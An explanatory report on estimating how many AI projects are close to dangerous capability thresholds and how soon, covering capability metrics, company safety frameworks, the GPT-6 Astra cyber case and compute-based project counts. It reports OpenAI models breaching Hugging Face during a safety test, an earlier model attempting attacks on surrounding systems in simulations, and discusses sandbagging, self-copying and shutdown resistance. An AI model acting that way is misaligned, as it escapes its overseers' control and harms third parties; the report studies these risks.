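# How many AI projects are close to dangerous capability, and how the time to danger is estimated

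## The question and the terms it needs

AI models may soon be able to cause harm on a very large scale, or help the people using them to do so. The dangers that researchers and AI companies name most often are cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over the models. Anyone who wants to prevent such harm needs to know who is close to building a model with those abilities and how far they have to go. Many proposals for governing AI assume that only a few projects are close and that one can estimate how soon they will get there.

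A project is an organisation or team that trains its own AI models, and it counts once however many models it has. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two separate projects. A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a model, or someone using it, cause large-scale harm if nothing stopped it. A model that refuses every dangerous request may therefore do no harm and still have the capability. The frontier is the highest capability that any project has reached at a given date, including by unreleased models that outsiders know of. To make "close to danger" measurable, developers and regulators set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. A project's time to danger is the calendar time until it crosses a given threshold.

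### Two claims that can come apart

Suppose that building a dangerous model takes a training run costing fifty billion dollars, and that only four organisations in the world can raise that much. Then few projects are close to dangerous capability. Suppose also that the capability appears abruptly once somebody finds a missing idea, and that nobody can say whether this will happen on the next training run or the tenth. An observer could then name all four candidates but couldn't estimate when any of them would reach dangerous capability.

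In a different case, the methods are public, the hardware is cheap, and forty organisations train models whose scores rise by the same amount every year. On that trend, all forty will reach the threshold in about two years. The date is then easy to estimate, and the belief that only a few projects matter is false.

Both cases are invented, but people have argued for something like each. Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world*, an essay written for the research group AI Impacts before ChatGPT, describes scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) before anyone can build a safe version. She reasoned that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. As for dates, *When is this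 worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that nobody knows. It argues that AI at the level of ChatGPT looked decades away in 2021 and then suddenly arrived, so the next qualitative improvement might take ten years or come tomorrow.

The two claims are connected because "near" has to mean near within some period. A project's lag is how much later, in calendar time, it reaches a given level of capability than the leading project did. If the leader's time to danger is T and a follower's lag L stays the same, the follower crosses the threshold after T + L. For example, four of fourteen projects might have lags of 0, 2, 3 and 5 months, and the other ten lags of 12 to 18 months. If the leader is six months from the threshold, four projects will have crossed it a year from now, and all fourteen within two years. A regulator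 who needs two years to pass a law would then face fourteen projects, rather than the four faced by one who can act in a year. One can measure the lags without any estimate of T, so the count and the date need separate evidence.

### Why the answers matter

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies, which rarely agree, all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). That day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. The point of such a plan is for companies and countries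 to act together. Each is under pressure not to slow down on its own, according to a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, which The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Whether joint action can work depends a good deal on the number of parties. Four companies form six pairs that have to trust each other, while forty form 780. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of keeping its word for a year, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them do is 0.95⁴, about 81%, for four parties, and 0.95⁴⁰, about 13%, for forty. The 95% is made up, and real companies' choices are hardly independent because they watch one another. Still, each added party is one more that may be the first to break the agreement. A promise might hold for a while among four companies, but forty would need something closer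 to a law with inspectors.

Even a small group may fail to coordinate. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Everything the companies have signed so far is voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the companies that signed on 29 September. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so the list of signatories can't be used as a list of projects close to dangerous capability.

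How long an agreement among the leaders keeps outsiders from catching up depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how fast they progress. If the four leaders agree to stop at some level of capability, a fifth project that is eight months behind and keeps its speed will reach that level eight months later. But the fifth project may not keep its speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that followers progress faster because of the leader, since they train on the outputs of its models (distillation) and adopt methods it has already proved. If the leader slows down or holds its models back, they have less to copy. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a follower's progress depends on the leader.

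A government can do harm by miscounting in either direction. If forty projects are near and it reaches an agreement with only four, the other thirty-six remain unrestrained. If only four are near and it regulates everyone, it burdens firms that pose no such danger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, makes a related argument that costly rules would favor established companies and stifle newcomers. That argument doesn't establish how many projects are near, but it adds a reason not to assume a number. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, refers to "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, a phrase loose enough to mean five or fifty.

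The date matters because safeguards take time to build. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Applying such a rule requires some warning that a threshold is coming. In the same month, according to Mother Jones, a few prominent safety researchers spoke of possible disaster within months, while most of their colleagues still expected the extreme risks to be years away.

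### How a frontier model is made

Building a model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains it to predict an enormous body of text and computer code, one small piece at a time. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions improve. Perplexity is the usual measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, together with other evaluations, for common benchmarks across the industry.

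Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, and a grader, often a program that checks the answer, scores each attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and reinforcement learning does much to turn that knowledge into the ability to complete long tasks.

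Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. A larger model, more text or more reinforcement learning increases training compute. Compute requires money, chips and electricity, so it is a rough guide to who could be near the frontier. It is rough because a project with better methods gets more capability from the same number of operations.

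Developers usually give a finished model to their own staff before releasing it to the public. The staff test it and use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which this use speeds up the development of more capable AI. At a factor of two, progress that would otherwise take a year takes six months.

This period of internal use is why the frontier includes unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites the breach as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge before release. The Decoder notes that one of the models involved was a more capable system that OpenAI had not yet released, so a list of public products would have left that model out.

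Developers can release a model in two ways. Most leading companies keep the parameters on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can monitor use, refuse some requests and withdraw the model. An open-weight model has trained parameters, also called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Once a project releases the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, the number of people with access to that capability no longer depends on the number of projects.

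### Measuring capability

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers make a serious effort to draw out its abilities. A model with poor tools or unclear instructions can fail at tasks it is capable of doing, so a low score may reflect poor testing as well as the model's limits. Several developers have published policies that explain how they will evaluate their models for severe risks and which precautions they will take. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, surveys these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

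Most evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark soon becomes saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and it can no longer distinguish between them. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

The first is the task horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it under the name "time horizon". METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, falling back on estimates where it has no reliable timings. The model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in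 which it cheated. A curve fitted to the results gives the probability of success for a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. Both horizons come from the same curve, and METR (2026) warns against treating them as independent estimates.

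The hours in a task horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to complete it. An AI model that succeeds is usually several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The times are for someone like a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project before, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can grade these tasks, so they resemble the exercises used in reinforcement learning. METR points out that this makes it hard to build a test that completely avoids overstating the models' ability.

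Task horizon is easy to confuse with time to danger because both are lengths of time. Estimating time to danger from a task horizon also requires a danger threshold and a rate of progress. Suppose a model has a task horizon of 25 hours and a regulator sets the danger threshold at 200 hours. The model's successors would have to double the horizon three times to reach the threshold, which would take eighteen months at six months per doubling, or a year at four.

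The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Few models have taken every test, so the method relies on overlaps. If one model took an easy and a middling benchmark, and another took the middling one and a hard one, their results on the shared test connect all three. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, by fitting the formula

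expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 73%. The zero and the size of a point are conventions, as on a temperature scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI.

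A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. This is a sound objection to comparing distances on the scale, but it has less force against lag, which needs only the dates when two projects reached the same score. If the leader reached 140 in March and a follower did in November, the lag is eight months, however much ability a point represents. But release dates can understate the lag. If the leader had used that model internally since the previous December and released it in March, and the follower released its own as soon as it was ready, the true lag is eleven months.

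### The steps of the assessment

Analysts first decide what level of capability counts as dangerous, because every later step measures a distance to that threshold. They then list the projects that could be near it, test the leaders, and measure how far the others lag behind. Extrapolating the leaders' trend to the threshold gives a first estimate of the time to danger, which analysts then correct for AI that speeds up AI research. They compare the result with published forecasts, and they search for small, hidden and specialised projects that the list may have missed.

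## Deciding what counts as dangerous

To decide whether a project is close to danger, analysts first describe a threat, including who might cause what harm and how an AI model would help. They then work out what the model would have to be able to do for the threat to become real. That ability is the capability threshold, and analysts look for test results that would show whether a model has it.

### From a threat to a threshold

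Developers set thresholds for only some harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, requires a type of capability to meet five criteria before the company tracks it. OpenAI must be able to trace a plausible path from the model to the harm and to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, and it must be one that people could not have caused in that form with the tools of 2021. It must also happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

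OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives a lower economic figure of tens of billions in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A cyberattack costing fifty billion dollars would therefore be a catastrophe by the Forum's definition but would not meet OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm.

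The most common threats in the twelve company policies that METR surveyed in December 2025 are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In biology, companies largely agree that the threat is a person with little training using a model to make a weapon that used to require experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), its members' thresholds are mostly versions of a model's ability to help such people significantly more than other available resources do. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each developer decides how much help meets the threshold.

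No single test shows whether a model has crossed this line, so developers combine several. These include tests of expert-level reasoning and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task when they have the model. Someone using a model that does well on all of them would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment and safeguards.

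The threat from automated AI research is that capabilities improve faster than developers can oversee them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for it. Loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developers never intended and they can't stop it, is harder to define. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum called such threats entirely novel, with no established way to assess them. OpenAI has split the problem into abilities it can study separately. They include a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to do badly in tests on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI has set no High or Critical threshold for any of these abilities, so nobody can say how far its models are from one.

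### A worked case: Astra and cyberattack

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher of the company's two cyber thresholds, and published enough evidence for outsiders to follow its reasoning.

The threat OpenAI describes is that a single actor could find and exploit flaws in every kind of software, and use them to hack military or industrial systems. A model acting on its own might do the same, or break into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The most serious attacks use zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

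OpenAI turned this threat into a threshold called Critical. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had enough evidence to conclude that the model was. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model develops attacks from known flaws, but this was weak evidence by itself because the model might have seen discussions of those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore tested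 Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, all disclosed between June and August. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and wrote much less text in the process. During the test, it also discovered and used two zero-days.

Experts then led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

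This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't exactly match the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published results cover a browser and an operating system. Both are difficult targets that much other software depends on, but neither is physical infrastructure like a power station. OpenAI also doesn't specify how much the experts guided the model. Classifying the results as "Critical" required judgement, and other people could have made that decision a month earlier or later.

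OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a model at Critical until it specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September, having concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient.

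### Four kinds of threshold

Critical is a capability threshold, the kind that companies use most. The Frontier Model Forum compares it with three others, based on compute, outcomes and risk. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that twenty groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a new model would raise the chance to 1%. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the chance of success:

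without the model: 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years

with the model: 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years

A risk threshold limits the expected frequency and severity of harm. It measures what people care about, but it requires estimates of the number of attempts and their chance of success, and nobody has reliable figures for either. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model contributes to a particular scenario, such as a novice making a known weapon. It leaves out the number of attempts and any scenario nobody thought to write down. A capability threshold is based only on whether the model can provide the help that would raise the chance of success. Testers can check this before release, but the result doesn't show whether anyone will try.

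A compute threshold is based only on training compute, not on any of these quantities. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, and outsiders can verify that amount more easily than a capability. But the threshold doesn't account for how good a project's methods are.

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Their answers varied most on whether some thresholds should use training compute. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that compute should be used to pick out models for closer scrutiny (0.79 on average), while those in the private sector slightly disagreed (−0.17). Respondents agreed much more widely that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

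Risk thresholds also had support. The experts agreed that risk estimates should inform decisions to release a model (1.22), but they were neutral (0.00) on strictly barring companies from releasing a model above the threshold, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable.

Companies use more than one kind of threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under European law, uses compute thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common two-step arrangement in which crossing a capability threshold triggers closer assessment, and the company then judges whether the risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place. A model can therefore cross the capability threshold and still go on sale, as Astra did.

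### The choice of baseline

A threshold based on how much a model helps needs a baseline for comparison. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon compares its models with what is publicly available now, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Suppose that novices with a 2021 search engine succeed at some dangerous task 5% of the time, and that a company sets its limit at an increase of ten percentage points. It then releases five models, each of which raises the success rate by four points, until the rate reaches 25%. The third model crosses the limit if the company keeps the 2021 baseline. If the baseline moves up with every release, no model crosses the limit, even though novices end up succeeding five times as often. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also says that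 fixed baselines could hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead.

The choice of baseline affects how many projects count as dangerous. If four projects have equally capable models, a fixed baseline puts all four on the same side of the line. With a moving baseline, the first to release may be over the line and the other three under it, because they add nothing to what is already available. A fixed baseline is better for counting projects.

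### What the companies have declared

The table gives the biology and cyber thresholds of three leading companies in shortened form.

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | Declared reached? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: High | Give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Yes, 2025 |
| OpenAI, biology: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production process without human intervention | No declaration known |
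| OpenAI, cyber: High | Automate entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks | Yes, February 2026 |
| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Yes, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help significantly with known chemical or biological weapons | Yes (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) |
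| Anthropic, CB-2 | Help significantly with new chemical or biological weapons | No (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift level 1 | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not established |

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way, but the company was still applying the April 2025 definitions in September 2026. Google DeepMind's wording is from version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quoted in December 2025. That framework also has capability levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment (an AI having aims that conflict with its developers' aims).

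OpenAI says it has passed its Critical threshold in cyber, so its time to danger for that threshold is zero. Its time to Critical in biology is unknown but greater than zero, unless its tests have missed something. Anthropic has passed its threshold for known weapons but, by its own judgement, not the one for new weapons. A claim that either company is "near danger" therefore needs to specify a threat and a level. The projects closest to danger may also differ by threat, because a company that trains its models heavily on code might lead in cyber while its models remain mediocre at biology.

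An analyst cannot treat one company's danger levels as equivalent to another's. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern new biological weapons, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by running the production of a regulated threat without human help. Comparing projects requires applying the same tests to all of them.

### Developers set and move their own thresholds

All three companies in the table set their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models have crossed them. In the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, the least-supported of the 98 statements was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08), and didn't want governments to decide alone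 either (−0.42).

The companies have changed their thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's framework had four levels of danger and covered persuasion. The second has two levels and leaves persuasion out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that the company would handle it by other means, such as restrictions on political campaigning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Although the models themselves had not changed, after the revision no amount of persuasive ability could take an OpenAI model across a threshold.

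Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. A company can also keep a threshold but weaken its response to a model that crosses it. In a list of complaints included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

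Companies can have legitimate reasons to revise a threshold. Astra has already reached the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI must add a higher one before anyone can use the framework to measure how dangerous Astra's successors become. Companies also sometimes judge against their own interests. OpenAI, for example, declared that a threshold had been crossed, which delayed its most important product.

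The law now partly limits companies' freedom to define dangerous capability. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Companies still choose the wording under both. An outside analyst can avoid this problem by using one dated definition for every project, even if companies later change theirs.

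### A test can miss a capability

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the more basic criticism that companies treat a test as an upper limit on what a model can do, when it only sets a lower limit. If a model builds a working attack, testers know that it can, but a failure may be due to poor testing or sandbagging. The essay gives its writers' own views, though it appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be disastrous if anyone builds it soon.

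They also object that the five frameworks they reviewed, from 2023 and early 2025, gave no figure for the risk that would remain after all safeguards. The frameworks also did not aim to estimate the chance that testers miss a dangerous capability, or that nobody has thought of the threat. NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would halt.

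The point about lower limits affects the count of projects. Suppose that five projects have crossed a threshold, and that each developer has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that all five crossings are detected is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is invented, but with any figure below 100%, the number of declared crossings is a minimum.

Companies have since answered part of the criticism. When a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI allows a cautious upper estimate of its ability to replace the measured score. In August 2026, the company also held back parts of its work on Astra before it had established that the model was at Critical. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, but Anthropic still states the report's main claims in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

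Collman and colleagues want numbers, even if they are guesses, so that other people can check and dispute them. The Frontier Model Forum explains that companies have few to offer because AI developers, unlike nuclear engineers, have no history of component failure rates to work from and depend mostly on expert opinion. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but the figure should still be included, because a reader can't argue with "very unlikely" without knowing whether it means one in twenty or one in a million.

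### Capability and harm

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that harm depends more on how people deploy AI and how well others defend against it than on what a model can do. On this view, listing capable projects is a poor way to measure danger, and governments should put most of their effort into defences outside the models.

In cybersecurity, the ability that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find and fix it. Anthropic now offers free scans of important public software, but defenders have to act quickly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. The company says it is making the change because a second model increasingly often finds the same flaw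 as the first. Some of the flaws it has reported remain undisclosed after more than 90 days, and it expects fixes in critical infrastructure to take longer than 30 days.

The developer's safeguards also matter. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are the company's own tests, and good behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real use. But they measure whether a model will use an ability it has, which a capability threshold does not. Amodei similarly thinks that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

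All this is a strong objection to treating a crossed threshold as a forecast of disaster, but a weaker objection to counting the projects that have crossed one, because safeguards can fail or disappear while the capability remains. A company may relax them under competitive pressure, a thief may copy the model, or the developer may release its weights. Limits on customers' access also would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since no customer was involved.

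The objection is also weaker in biology than in cyber. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but developing a vaccine and getting it to a population takes far longer. For a new pathogen that is deadly and spreads easily, OpenAI sees "few available societal safeguards". With so few outside defences, the risk depends much more on which projects have the capability and what they do with it.

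## Listing the projects that could be near

No public register of projects with dangerous capabilities exists, so analysts list candidates based on what they can observe. They can select projects by stated aim, training compute, hardware, revenue, or their models' benchmark rankings. An evaluator may also simply choose which developers to examine. These methods have produced lists ranging from two to 72 projects.

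At this stage it is better for the list to be too long than too short, because a project included by mistake will drop out once somebody tests its models, while a missing project may never be tested at all.

### Projects that declare an aim

One rule is to count the organisations that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to find all of them. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, he searched eleven earlier technical surveys, years of AGI journals and conference proceedings, two online lists and web search results. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's London laboratory) and the academic Human Brain Project in Lausanne.

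Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. They could identify 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so the first survey had found fewer than two-thirds that many. Both surveys relied on public information, and the second searched mainly in English, so 72 was a minimum.

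A project counted if it described itself as working on AGI or was trying to build something people would regard as AGI. It also needed some visible activity in the previous three years, but a blog post was enough. A project that had publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Groups that claimed to work on AGI but showed little other sign of doing so went on a separate list.

Many of the 72 projects were never near the frontier. Most were small to medium-sized, and the smallest category had about five full-time staff or fewer. Many were university groups that built computer models of human thought to learn how the mind works. Two of the four largest, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, were academic brain research projects. Today's frontier models came instead from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and a team of five could not have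 paid for the compute.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that did only deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these groups to examine individually, and they would have dominated the results. The survey therefore included OpenAI and DeepMind, which had declared that aim, but left out deep-learning groups that had the same skills and had not declared it. Such a list also goes out of date, since new groups such as Anthropic, founded in 2021, appear after it is compiled.

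Fitzgerald and colleagues knew that a project's capacity to build AGI mattered more than its size or stated goals, but they couldn't measure capacity well from public statements. Projects can easily claim to be pursuing AGI, and those with something to hide won't disclose their aims.

### Counting by training compute

Training compute is better evidence of capacity because it costs money. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that it thinks took less but can't rule out. The list stops around mid-2025, so the true number is now higher.

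Those 33 models came from twelve developers. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. The others came from Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the United States, ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Huawei in China, Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Counting each model as a separate project would nearly triple the apparent number of parties to an agreement.

A fixed compute threshold includes projects that are far from the frontier. Aramco's model took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fortieth of the 4.6 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok-3. The threshold also excludes some capable projects. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have no models among the 33. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B just missed the threshold, at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

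Many of the estimates are rough. When a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI often estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Another approach is to move the line as the frontier moves, for example by counting every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The largest run on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3, so the line would be at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six of the models with a numerical estimate are above it, and they come from five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Eight more models have no numerical estimate, but they are all from OpenAI or Google, so they can't add a project. Moving the line cuts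 the number of projects from twelve to five. Meta only just qualifies, with a version of Llama 4 that it was still training when Epoch AI made the estimate.

In its wider database, Epoch AI instead calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. This rule fixes the number of models in advance, but two developers could fill all five places.

### Forecasting the number of models

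A regulator that sets a threshold also needs to know how many models will exceed it later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number to the end of 2028, using Epoch AI's database of notable models.

They began with the total compute available for AI, and expected it to grow about 4.1-fold a year. Past training runs suggested a factor of 6.3, and another researcher's analysis of chip supply and spending suggested 3.4. They trusted the second figure three times as much:

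(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and to running models for users.

Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models in one size band together used roughly ten times as much compute as models a tenth their size, so models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total. Kumar and Manning let the largest single run use between 5% and 50% of the total. They drew model sizes at random until the compute in each size band ran out, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times to get a range of outcomes.

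The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts are 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 24 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The count is much steadier when the line moves with the largest run. In each year from 2025 to 2028, the median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run is 14 to 16, although the intervals extend from 6 to 35. The number stays the same if the total compute used by these models and the compute used by each one grow at the same rate. For example, if the models share 90 units of compute and use 6 each, there are 15 of them. If both amounts quadruple the next year, 360 divided by 24 is still 15. With a fixed line, the count keeps rising because ordinary models eventually grow past it.

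To check their method, Kumar and Manning applied it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years and the intervals are wide. For 2021, the median estimate was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, with an interval of 5 to 34, and the actual count was 19. The result for 2024 is more encouraging because they left that year's data out of the fit. They estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, against 24 in Epoch AI's records, although they supplied the size of the year's largest model by hand.

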